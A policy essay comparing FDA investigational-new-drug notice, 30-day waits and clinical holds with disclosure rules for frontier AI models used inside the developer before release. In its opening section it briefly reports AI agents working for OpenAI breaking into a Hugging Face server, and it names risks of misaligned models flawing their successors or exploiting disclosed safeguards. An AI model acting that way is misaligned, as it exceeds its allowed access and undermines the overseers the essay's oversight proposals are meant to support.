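# Investigational new drug rules as a precedent for disclosure before internal AI deployment

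## Drug trials, AI releases and the question of when to disclose

In the United States, a company or researcher must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing an unapproved drug in people. FDA then has 30 days to review the plan and can order the applicant not to start. This happens years before anyone may sell the drug. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, mostly meet their disclosure duties when they release a model to outsiders. By then their own staff, and sometimes a few chosen customers, may already have used it. Drug law is therefore an obvious place to look for a rule that applies earlier. But people who invoke FDA in debates about AI usually have a different part of drug law in mind, which makes the comparison easy to get wrong.

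### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first screens a molecule for useful activity and tests in animals how poisonous it is. Researchers who use a drug only in test tubes or laboratory animals don't need an investigational new drug application (IND), provided that they follow the shipping rules. FDA's part begins when the sponsor wants to try the molecule in humans, according to FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*. The sponsor is whoever initiates the trial and takes responsibility for it, usually a manufacturer but possibly a university, a public agency or a single physician. Most INDs have no commercial purpose, according to an archived handbook page, FDA's *Investigational New Drug Application*. A sponsor has to file because it plans to give the substance to a person, whether or not anyone hopes to sell it.

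The IND contains three kinds of information. Animal data let FDA judge whether a first human test is reasonably safe. Manufacturing data show whether the company can produce consistent batches. Trial protocols set out what the investigators will do to the subjects and who the investigators are. Legally, the IND is a request for an exemption. Federal law bans shipping a drug across state lines without an approved marketing application, so a sponsor needs the exemption to supply doctors in several states. US federal law has no comparable default ban on AI models from which developers would need an exemption.

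Trials in people then run through three phases, which may overlap. The typical figures below come from *Step 3*, FDA's guide to clinical research for the general public.

| Phase | People | What researchers look for | Length of study | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Tolerable doses and acute side effects | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Early signs of benefit and further side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
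| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Benefit in a specific population, and rarer or slower side effects | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

Multiplying those shares leaves six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1. *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*, in the medical reference work MSD Manuals, gives longer typical times of 1.5, 2 and 3.5 years for the three phases, plus six months to a year for the FDA's final review. On those figures, a drug takes about seven and a half to eight years to get from the first human dose to permission to sell.

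While a drug is under investigation, FDA's regulations, published online in the eCFR as *Investigational New Drug Application*, forbid its sponsor to distribute it commercially, test-market it or promote it as safe or effective. The sponsor needs FDA's written permission to charge trial subjects for the drug, and may then recover only its direct costs.

After the trials, the sponsor submits the results to FDA with manufacturing and other data, in an application that *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes as massive. FDA then decides whether to approve the drug for marketing. If it does, it continues to supervise the drug through further trials, inspections and reports of adverse events.

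### From training to public release

Frontier AI has no official list of stages, and usage varies between authors. A workable division has five.

In training, the developer adjusts a model's parameters using very large amounts of data, first in a long general run and then in shorter ones that shape its behaviour. In pre-release testing, before anyone relies on the model for real work, developers run trials and evaluations to measure what it can do, how it behaves and how easily someone could misuse it. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model for real work, such as writing code, running experiments or generating training data for the next model. With partner access, selected outside organisations receive the model before the public does, or instead of the public. Public release makes the model available to customers generally, through a product, a programming interface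 or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Internal deployment has been the hardest of the five to define. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, limit the term to systems that a developer makes available exclusively to itself. Kwon and Casper (2026) do the same in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They also distinguish deployment, when a system is performing tasks and generating value, from development, when it is still being built. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively". A model can have customers while also helping to build or evaluate its successor inside the company, and an exclusive definition would stop covering it once the first customer gained access.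 They instead consider whether the model does "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure. Their point seems right for a discussion of disclosure, because selling access to a model doesn't change what it can reach on the developer's own servers.

The stages also do not follow a strict order. Anthropic's Mythos model was deployed internally while still in development. Charnock and colleagues quote the company's description of it as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". OpenAI's researchers also used Codex, the company's coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Partner access can take the place of public release for some time. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security holes in software. In June *What Should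 Be Done*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as apparently restricted, at the government's request, to a small set of US companies. A model can also return to an earlier stage. The same newsletter recounted that the Trump administration had revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, over security fears.

Some models may never reach the last stage. Stix and colleagues expected in 2025 that companies would keep a growing number of their most capable systems in-house, possibly for the systems' whole working life, because automating scarce research labour could be worth more than selling access. Outsiders have little means of checking this forecast. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Stix and colleagues cite, said that very little is publicly known about internal deployments.

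Stages of drug development also overlap, but a sponsor may not give the first human dose before an IND is in effect or sell the drug in the ordinary way before marketing approval. No comparable rules set the order of events for an AI model. The developer can also benefit from the model at every stage after training, while a drug sponsor cannot, because it may not distribute the drug commercially before approval.

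### Which gate "an FDA for AI" refers to

Drugs thus face two reviews, and public debate about AI has concentrated on the one before sale. In 2023 the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like" regime to evaluate large-scale deployment. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reported in 2026 that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, wants companies to prove to a federal regulator that a model is safe before they release it to the public, just as drug makers must convince FDA with "about $1 billion worth of work". In an earlier interview, summarised in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he asked for statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm. He cited thalidomide, the 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as the result of releasing first and suing later. FDA weighs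 good against harm on statistical evidence when it decides whether to approve a drug for marketing. The cost Hinton mentions also belongs to that stage, since Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main expense of such a regime is the experiments that precede the regulator's decision.

An IND requires much less than approval does. A sponsor has to show that the drug will not expose people to unreasonable risks in a small, closely watched study, but not that it works. FDA's reviewers concentrate on safety in phase 1. For phases 2 and 3, they also assess whether the trials are scientifically good enough to support a later marketing application. The amount of information they expect depends on how novel the drug is, its known or suspected risks, and how far development has gone. So someone could accept an IND-style rule for AI and reject an approval regime, or the reverse, without contradiction.

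A few authors distinguish disclosure before testing from disclosure before sale. *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of FDA oversight by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, notes that developers face approval gates both before testing on humans and before sale. It recommends a pre-market gate for foundation models (general-purpose AI models) and, separately, a duty to notify regulators of large training runs. Kwon and Casper rely on the earlier gate. They point out that drug companies send the FDA their trial protocols before testing and results during it, when the risks are least understood, while AI developers have to disclose little until release. Carpenter and Ezell are more interested in approval regulation as a whole, which they define as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's veto, and they doubt that a simple version would suit frontier AI.

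American policy in 2026 shows how easily people confuse the gates. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared a planned White House framework to the FDA. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) pointed out that the leaked draft was voluntary and ruled out any mandatory licence. The draft would have given the government 90 days of access to certain models before launch. President Trump postponed it in May and signed a reduced version on 2 June that lets companies offer their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before public release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body with the same 30-day interval. Under his plan, described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop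 AI from breaking the world*, sharing models would be voluntary at first, and passing the body's tests could later become a condition of deployment in the US market.

The IND's 30-day period matches the one in the executive order and Hassabis's plan only by coincidence. The IND's 30 days run before the first person takes the drug, whereas the other two count back from public release, when a developer's staff may already have been using the model for some time.

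### Four things that "disclosure" can mean

Proposals also differ in what they would have a developer do. The word "disclosure" can refer to any of four arrangements, which a law may combine or keep separate.

*Notice* means giving information to a public authority, often in confidence. An IND is a form of notice. SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI, also requires notice. Large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

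A *wait* is a period after notice during which the developer may not go ahead. A rule can require notice without requiring a wait. A quarterly summary, for example, can describe use that began weeks earlier. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that David Sacks, the technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, praised the shorter interval in the June order because laboratories could comply without delaying releases.

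*A power to stop* lets an authority forbid or suspend the activity. The FDA can do this to drug trials by imposing a clinical hold. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a similar power over AI. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that his proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests. As reported, the proposed power applies to release, and whether anyone should be able to halt a model's use inside the company is a separate question.

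*Publication* makes information available to everyone. AI developers usually do this through a system card, a document on a model's abilities, limits and risks that is commonly issued at release. Publication and notice suit different kinds of information. Charnock and colleagues recommend high-level or redacted summaries for the public and fuller details for regulators and trusted third parties, since a full public account of internal safeguards could help competitors, attackers or a misaligned model. Under the June order, confidentiality and nondisclosure terms cover all federal access to models. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it.

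The IND procedure combines notice, a waiting period and a power to stop the trial. An AI law could copy all three or only the notice, but the waiting period and the power to stop would each need their own justification. A regulator learns something from a notice even if it cannot act on it immediately, while a waiting period delays the developer whether or not the regulator reads the file.

### The question

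Rules in force or under discussion in the United States and Europe impose most of their duties at public release or market entry, though there are exceptions, such as SB 53. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says that whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment "remains an open question". Kwon and Casper trace the pattern to product regulation, which assumes that development and deployment are separate in time and that the danger comes from outside use. Both assumptions are open to doubt when a company uses its strongest model to write its own software and help design the next model. The dangers researchers associate with such use include theft of the model, misuse by insiders, and flaws that a faulty or misaligned model introduces into its successors. A model can also affect outsiders without reaching customers. Earlier in 2026, agents working on a task for OpenAI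 broke into a server of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

If disclosure duties begin only at public release, which uses and risks come before them, and does drug law offer a workable way to cover those uses? The answer to the first question depends on what developers do with unreleased models and what existing laws already cover. The answer to the second depends on how well the IND has worked for drugs, whether any event in an AI model's development or use resembles the first human dose closely enough to trigger disclosure, and whether a regulator could learn as much from an AI developer's filing as FDA learns from animal data and a trial protocol.

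## How FDA's notice, 30-day wait and power to hold a trial work

Until the 1960s, FDA reviewed a new drug only when a firm wanted to sell it. Congress moved the first review earlier, to the start of human testing, after the scandal over thalidomide, a sleeping pill that was never sold in the United States but reached thousands of American patients. The 30-day wait and the formal procedure for stopping a trial came later.

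### Thalidomide in American trials

People who warn against releasing products too early, including Hinton, often cite thalidomide. The drug went on sale in Europe in about 1957, but FDA never approved it in the United States. Most of the known harm there came from tablets that a drug firm gave to doctors while it waited for approval.

The firm, Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey had joined FDA as a medical officer the month before, and her supervisors gave her the file because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. At that time, a drug was approved automatically unless FDA objected within sixty days. Kelsey recalled in reminiscences published by FDA that she, a chemist and a pharmacologist all found gaps in the file. Many of the doctors' reports in it were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Merrell sent more material, which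 the reviewers also found incomplete.

Early in 1961, Kelsey read in the British Medical Journal that long-term use of thalidomide could cause a painful nerve disorder in the arms and feet. She asked what the drug might do to a fetus over several months, but Merrell had no adequate data. On 30 November 1961, the firm told FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Merrell formally withdrew its own application in March 1962.

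Throughout this period, American doctors were giving the drug to patients. Federal law let a firm supply an unapproved drug for "investigation" without telling FDA where it went. Merrell had given FDA the names of thirty or forty investigators, and in December 1961 it sent a warning to only a similarly limited group. Kelsey and her colleagues assumed nobody else had the drug. In April 1962 the heart specialist Helen Taussig showed them photographs and case histories she had collected in Germany, and FDA then asked Merrell for a complete list of doctors. The list had more than 1,000 names. Merrell had distributed over 2.5 million tablets, and the doctors had given them to nearly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant.

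Much of this was an investigation in name only. Merrell had told doctors that the drug would soon be on the market and that they did not need to worry much about keeping records. In instructions to sales staff, which FDA later obtained, the company treated the distribution as a way to familiarize doctors with the product. Many patients did not know they were taking an unapproved drug.

FDA staff then visited doctors to collect leftover tablets and ask about pregnancies. FDA used these visits and birth statistics to link ten cases of phocomelia (missing or severely shortened limbs) to tablets from the American trials, and seven or more to tablets that people had obtained abroad. This breakdown comes from Kelsey, whose agency did the tracing, though some accounts attribute all seventeen cases to the trials. She did not claim the count was complete, and nobody knows how many miscarriages and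 stillbirths the drug caused.

A filing before the trials would probably not have kept thalidomide out of them, because FDA's pharmacologist thought the animal data looked good, apart from a question about how much of the drug the animals absorbed. But FDA would have known from the filing who had the tablets. Without one, FDA did not receive the full list of doctors until 25 April 1962, almost five months after Merrell got the news from Germany.

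### From notice to a waiting period

Most Americans first heard about the near disaster with thalidomide on 15 July 1962, when The Washington Post put the story on its front page, as Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* recounts. Congress had been arguing over new drug laws for five or six years. According to FDA's biographical note on Kelsey, the near disaster "helped to pass a pending bill", which became the 1962 Drug Amendments.

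FDA issued regulations for investigational drugs the following year. Kelsey thought the greatest change was that, before any testing in people, a company had to file much the same information that an IND contains today. The company also had to give FDA the name of each new investigator, report at least once a year, and tell FDA immediately about severe or alarming side effects. Senator Jacob Javits of New York had asked whether people knew they were taking investigational drugs, and Congress had added a requirement for patients' consent to the bill at the last minute.

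Kelsey's summary of the new duties does not include a waiting period. FDA added one later, so for a time drug law required notice before the first dose but did not require a wait between the two. The wait was in force by June 1983, when FDA's *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983) described it as an established step.

The 1983 document proposed a general overhaul, which FDA completed in 1987. Its main idea was to review safety first and scientific quality later, as FDA does now. Only about 20 percent of new compounds that entered human testing reached a marketing application, so it made little sense to demand evidence good enough for an application at the start. Sponsors would also be freer to design and revise their phase 1 studies. The final rule, FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), estimated that sponsors would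 save a net $4.9 million a year and detailed when and how FDA could impose a clinical hold.

During the overhaul, FDA considered letting outside bodies do the first review. In 1981 it had asked whether the committees that review the ethics of trials at hospitals and universities could take over some INDs. It received more than 200 responses, and no category of respondents favoured giving these committees sole responsibility. Most said the committees lacked expertise in toxicology, chemistry and pharmacology. In 1983 FDA raised a different option, in which a sponsor could choose between FDA and a private "outside review board". Supporters expected these boards to limit their reviews to patient safety, and thought FDA could save its staff's time, since many drugs never get beyond phase 1. Opponents feared that sponsors would shop around for lenient reviewers, and that a board might depend on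 an institution that received grants from the sponsor. FDA would also have had to set standards for the boards and inspect them, which could use up the time saved.

In 1987 FDA only asked for more comments on a possible pilot. The objections to private boards would also apply to private auditors whom a developer selects and pays to audit its AI models.

Congress wrote the 30-day wait into statute in 1997 through the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act. The wait and FDA's power to impose a hold are now in section 505(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA can change many details by regulation, but only Congress can abolish the wait.

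### Who has to file

Section 505 bans shipping unapproved drugs between states and provides an exemption for research. The working rules are in part 312 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, June 2026).

A "clinical investigation" triggers the duty to file. The term means any experiment in which one or more people receive a drug, and an experiment is any use of a drug except the use of a marketed drug in ordinary medical practice. The duty applies however small the trial or its budget, even if nobody suspects that the drug is dangerous. Laws on frontier AI, by contrast, each set a threshold for the models they cover.

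Some research on drugs already on the American market is exempt from these rules. The researchers must not intend the study to support a new use, a significant change in the label or, for prescription drugs, a significant change in advertising. They must have ethics review and the subjects' informed consent, and must not promote the drug for the use under study. The study must not involve a dose, a way of giving the drug or a choice of patients that significantly increases the risks or makes them less acceptable.

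Commenters in the 1980s complained that this last condition was vague, so FDA gave examples. Giving a marketed tablet as a capsule should not normally require an IND, but FDA would presume that switching to an intravenous form does. The wording about acceptability came from a commenter who pointed out that a high dose approved for a very serious illness might be wrong in a study of a milder one, because those patients would have less reason to risk the same side effects.

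Investigators usually decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, and FDA advises them if they ask. FDA also promised to accept data from a study whose sponsor had reasonably believed it was exempt, if the study was ethically and scientifically sound. So even a trigger as simple as the first human dose needs guidance on borderline cases, mostly new uses of familiar products.

### What the sponsor sends

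The filing begins with a signed form in which the sponsor promises not to start the trial before the IND is in effect and to have an ethics board review every study. The form also names the people who will monitor the trial and evaluate safety information.

The next item is a general plan for the first year. According to the eCFR, the sponsor explains why it wants to study the drug, what kinds of trials it intends to run and roughly how many patients will take part. It also describes any severe risks that animal data or experience with related drugs suggest. If any country has stopped the sale or testing of the drug over safety or effectiveness, the sponsor must say where and why. Kelsey had to learn about thalidomide's nerve damage from a medical journal, although the European labels already carried a warning.

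The sponsor must include a protocol for each planned study. For phase 1, this can be little more than an outline with the number of subjects, the reasons for excluding people and the dosing plan, but it must give full detail on anything critical to safety, such as monitoring vital signs and blood chemistry. Protocols for phases 2 and 3 must describe every aspect of the study. The sponsor may limit its first filing to the studies it wants to begin when the 30 days are over, according to FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 2*.

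The sponsor must give FDA more than its own summary of the safety evidence. For each animal study that mainly supports the proposed trial, it must supply a full tabulation of the data so that FDA's toxicologists can draw their own conclusions. It must also identify the people who judged the trial reasonably safe, describe their qualifications, and say where inspectors can find the original records. It must state whether the laboratories followed FDA's standards of good practice and, if they did not, explain why. FDA also gets a copy of the brochure given to most investigators, which summarises what is known about the drug and its likely side effects. FDA can ask for any other relevant information.

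FDA can terminate an IND if the sponsor makes a false statement about a material fact or omits required information. FDA normally first gives the sponsor 30 days to correct or explain the problem, and then an opportunity for a hearing. If continuing the trial would pose an immediate and substantial danger to health, FDA must terminate the IND at once and hold any hearing afterwards.

### Thirty days, and what silence means

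An IND takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA orders a hold. FDA confirms the date of receipt in writing and can clear the trial sooner. Until the IND takes effect or FDA clears the trial, the sponsor may not ship the drug to its investigators, and they may not give it to anyone.

A trial can therefore begin without FDA's approval. Some commenters on the overhaul thought the word "application" hid this, and one proposed calling the filing an investigational new drug notice. FDA kept the familiar name but defined it as a synonym for the old official title, "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug". It agreed that sponsors did not need approval but pointed out that it still reviewed their studies before they began.

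The one exception is emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, for instance because they are unconscious. Such a trial needs a separate IND and FDA's written authorisation, so it cannot start just because FDA has not objected within 30 days.

Treating silence as permission protects sponsors from delays caused by a backlog at FDA, but it also means that a trial could begin without anyone there having read the file properly. Kelsey described the same worry about the old sixty-day limit on marketing applications. Staff feared that somebody "asleep at the switch" would let a drug through, and she understood that this had happened once. FDA must now approve a drug before it can go on sale, but a trial can still begin if the agency does not respond.

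Lawmakers writing a 30-day wait into an AI law would face the same choice of whether to treat the regulator's silence as permission or refusal. If silence means permission, the regulator needs enough qualified reviewers to assess notices within the 30 days. Otherwise, a shortage of reviewers would delay developers.

FDA and sponsors also talk before and during the 30 days. FDA can point out weaknesses in a filing or suggest a different design, but the sponsor may ignore this advice unless FDA orders a hold. In September 2026 FDA (2026) announced the final design of a pilot to test whether more of the work can happen before the 30 days begin. Sponsors will prepare their filings with outside research institutions, and FDA will review individual parts as they come in, hoping to find problems early enough to avoid a hold. Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*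 (2026) put the first group at eight to ten pairs of sponsors and institutions, which FDA is to select by 18 December.

The pilot does not change FDA's authority over INDs. But FDA's budget submission for 2027 proposes legislation for a faster alternative to the IND for some phase 1 trials, according to Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* (2026).

### Grounds for a clinical hold

FDA may stop a phase 1 trial only on listed grounds. It can act if subjects face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators lack the right training and experience, or if their brochure is misleading or materially incomplete. It can also act if the filing does not contain enough of the required information to assess the risks, or if a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm reproduction or a fetus.

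FDA can stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous if the sponsor has not given it enough information to judge the risks. A regulator that had to show danger first would be in a much weaker position with a new product, because the developer has most of the evidence.

FDA can also hold a phase 2 or 3 study if its design is clearly deficient for its purpose. It has more grounds for holding studies that are not designed as adequate and well-controlled trials, including a finding by FDA's commissioner that the study would not be in the public interest.

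FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of problems with proposed trials. The drug may contain impurities that suggest a health hazard, or may not stay chemically stable throughout the trial. The animal studies may be too short or use too low a dose to support the dosing the sponsor plans for people. A protocol may fail to include monitoring for a toxic effect found in earlier studies. In one example, the sponsor planned to dose all the subjects at the same time even though the drug could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

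Before ordering a hold, FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The director of the division that reviews the drug usually issues the order, which can be given by telephone, and then has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. If the trial has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If the trial is running, investigators may not start new subjects on the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

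To get the hold lifted, the sponsor has to respond to every deficiency. FDA must answer a complete response within 30 calendar days. Unlike after the initial 30-day wait, the trial may not proceed until FDA gives permission, even if FDA misses its deadline.

A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask for reconsideration, but the hold stays in force meanwhile. Some commenters wanted a right to talk to the responsible official before a hold took effect. Another accepted immediate holds where subjects' safety and rights were at stake, but wanted all other holds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. FDA defended immediate holds in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3*, arguing that reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue. An appeal that suspended the hold would let people receive the drug while the appeal was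 pending.

### Ethics boards and consent

Each study also needs ethical review by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee responsible for protecting research subjects. The board must approve the study before it begins and keep it under review, whereas a study can proceed without FDA's explicit approval if the agency does not object. A sponsor whose 30 days have passed still cannot start without the board's approval, and that approval does not shorten the 30 days.

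Subjects must also give informed consent, apart from narrow exceptions such as the emergency research described above. Even a fully informed volunteer may not take the drug before the IND is in effect, because FDA judges separately whether the risk is reasonable.

### After the first 30 days

The waiting period normally applies once for each IND. The sponsor can begin a later study under the same IND as soon as it has sent FDA the new protocol and received the ethics board's approval, in either order. Under the rules in the eCFR, this applies to both small follow-up studies and phase 3 trials with thousands of patients.

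Significant changes to a running study follow the same procedure. The sponsor must submit an amendment before it raises the dose, treats subjects for longer, significantly increases their number, or drops a test that monitors safety. If subjects face an apparent immediate hazard, the sponsor can change the protocol at once and notify FDA and the board afterwards. Phase 1 investigators can wait until the annual report to disclose changes that do not affect critical safety assessments.

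Another reason FDA gave in the 1987 preamble for making holds immediate was that sponsors could significantly change a study's direction or scope "without any advance notice". This was slightly overstated, since FDA must receive an amendment before the sponsor acts on it, but the sponsor can act the same day.

FDA can declare an IND inactive if no subject has entered a study for two years, or if all its studies have been on hold for at least a year. The sponsor then has to submit its new plan and wait another 30 days before resuming. FDA also offers sponsors a meeting after phase 2 to discuss the design of the large trials, but under the regulations, scheduling this meeting is not meant to delay the trials.

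For later trials, FDA thus relies on a flow of information, backed by its power to impose a hold at any time. Sponsors must report unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions that the drug may have caused within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information. They must report other serious and unexpected suspected reactions within 15 calendar days of deciding that the case qualifies. A slow assessment can therefore delay these reports, although sponsors must review safety information promptly. FDA's 1987 rule set the first limit at 3 working days, by telephone, and the second at 10 working days.

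The rules count a reaction as serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital, causes lasting disability or leads to a birth defect. It is unexpected if the investigators' brochure does not list it, or lists it only in a milder or more general form. There must also be some evidence that the drug caused it. A single case can be enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as liver injury. For events that are common among the patients being studied anyway, the sponsor has to compare how often they occur with and without the drug.

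The 15-day limit also applies to new animal results that suggest a significant risk to people, even if someone else did the study. The sponsor sends these reports to FDA and to every investigator it supplies with the drug. Merrell's first warning letter, in December 1961, did not reach most of the doctors who had thalidomide.

The sponsor also sends an overview each year, within 60 days of the anniversary of the IND. It lists the subjects who died, with the causes, and those who dropped out in connection with an adverse event. It gives the number of people who entered each study, any results so far and the plan for the coming year.

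### A worked example

The trial and dates below are invented, but the deadlines follow FDA's rules. The sponsor wants to give a new drug to 24 healthy volunteers, and its protocol has everyone in a group take the first dose on the same morning.

| Date | Event | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | FDA receives the IND | Without a hold, the trial may begin on 2 April |
| 27 March | Talks with the sponsor fail, and FDA orders a hold by telephone because of the simultaneous dosing | FDA must explain the hold in writing by 26 April |
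| 12 May | The sponsor submits a complete response, with a new protocol that spaces out the first doses | FDA must answer by 11 June |
| 6 June | FDA lifts the hold | The trial may begin if the ethics board has approved the new protocol |
| 16 June | The first volunteer takes the drug | Safety reporting applies |
| 2 February 2026 | The sponsor submits a protocol for a phase 2 study in 150 patients | The study needs the ethics board's approval but no new wait |
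| 5 February | The ethics board approves the study | The study may begin at once |
| 6 February | The first patient takes the drug | Safety reporting continues |
| 7 April | The sponsor learns of an unexpected, life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused | The report must reach FDA by 14 April |

The first dose came 105 days after the filing. The phase 2 study, in six times as many people, began four days after FDA received its protocol. By then FDA had the volunteers' results, if the sponsor had reported them, and it could have ordered a hold on any of those four days. But it had no guaranteed time to read the new protocol before the first patient took the drug. If the April reaction showed an unreasonable risk, FDA could suspend the study by telephone.

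## What the 30-day review has caught, missed and cost

Most new trials get through the 30 days without a clinical hold. FDA staff reviewed all 1,410 first-time INDs that the agency's drug centre received in the year to September 2013, and found that FDA had put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days. According to FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?*, an interview about this research, people concerned with rare diseases had complained that drug development was too slow. FDA put 11.8% of filings for rare diseases on hold, compared with 8.3% of other filings, but it lifted 19 of the 25 rare-disease holds within a year, compared with 45 of the other 100.

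The hold letters cited problems with the trial plan in 67 cases, with the quality of the product in 60 and with the animal studies in 39. Some letters cited more than one of these. In 62 of the 67 trial-plan cases, reviewers objected to missing safeguards, such as rules for choosing patients or for deciding when to stop dosing, but had no sign that the drug had harmed anyone. The other five plans failed to account for a hazard already known from the drug or its relatives. Seven sponsors had left out all or major parts of the section on manufacturing. The clearest warnings came from the animal studies. In about a third of the 39 cases, the animals had shown toxic effects that ruled out giving the drug to people for the time being.

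Of the 125 held trials, 64 got clearance within a year, after a median of 111 days. The other 61 were either withdrawn by their sponsors or still on hold.

Holds have since become more common. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reported a 36% increase since 2014. FDA imposed 747 holds in 2022, up from an average of 557 a year from 2011 to 2016, according to figures it released under the Freedom of Information Act. Between 2014 and 2021 holds rose by 66% and applications by 43%, so holds per application rose by about 16%. The annual totals are far above 125, presumably because they include holds on trials already under way and on products that other FDA centres review.

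The hold rate for cancer drugs looks similar to the overall rate. Of 956 cancer products in INDs filed from 2014 to 2017, FDA put 75 on hold (7.8%), two thirds of them before phase 1 began. *Investigational new drugs submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, by Lavoie, Fiorentino and colleagues, found similar deficiencies recurring across hold letters for cell and gene therapies. More recently, holds on these therapies fell while holds on drugs reached a 12-year high, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*.

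These numbers don't measure how many volunteers the review saved from harm. That is unknown, because nobody runs the trial a sponsor first proposed alongside the corrected version. The count also omits defects that sponsors fixed during the 30 days to avoid a hold, or before filing because they expected FDA to look. A rising hold rate could mean worse filings, riskier products or stricter reviewers. Outsiders can't easily tell which, since FDA must keep the deficiencies in individual INDs confidential and the public mostly hears of holds from companies that have to inform their investors. Still, reviewers found a defect worth stopping for in about one filing in eleven, and sponsors could often repair it.

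### Four trials that regulators had allowed

The failures are easier to see. In each of the following trials, a regulator had reviewed the plan before the first dose. Two took place in Europe, where the law required approval from both a national regulator and an ethics committee, so the volunteers had at least as much formal protection as volunteers in American trials.

In 1993, fifteen patients with hepatitis B began taking the antiviral drug fialuridine at the National Institutes of Health. In the thirteenth week one of them developed liver failure, and the doctors stopped the drug for everyone. Seven patients still suffered severe liver damage. Five died, and two survived with transplants. FDA had received animal studies, which had not revealed the danger, and results from earlier trials in which people took the drug for four weeks at most. An FDA task force later concluded that the drug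 might have caused some deaths and liver injuries among those earlier patients, which their doctors had blamed on existing illness or other medicines. The Institute of Medicine reviewed the same trials and found in 1995 that the researchers had not been careless. Any fault lay in how people interpreted and reported the earlier cases. FDA would not have discovered the danger by spending a second month on the original filing.

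Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused him with an engineered virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene, and he died four days later. The plan FDA had reviewed set a limit on patients' ammonia levels and conditions for stopping the trial. FDA's inspectors found that the researchers had treated Gelsinger although his ammonia was over the limit, and had not promptly reported severe liver reactions in earlier patients that should have halted the trial. The consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after high doses of a related virus. In 2005 the university paid the government about $517,000 to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. The reviewed plan contained safeguards that might have saved Gelsinger, but the failures in conduct and reporting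 happened after the review.

In 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate the immune system, and two others received a placebo. Within hours, all six had a violent immune reaction and their organs began to fail. All six survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers. The sponsor had correctly told the British regulator that monkeys tolerated a dose 500 times higher, but the monkeys' immune cells did not respond to the antibody as human cells did. The regulator's investigation found no contamination or dosing error. An expert group under Gordon Duff concluded that the sponsor's tests had met the requirements of the time but had not predicted a safe dose for humans.

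The trial's design made this worse because the investigators dosed the men about ten minutes apart, and all six had the drug before the first reaction was apparent. Duff's group recommended spacing out the first doses and basing the starting dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, both of which a reviewer can require before a trial starts.

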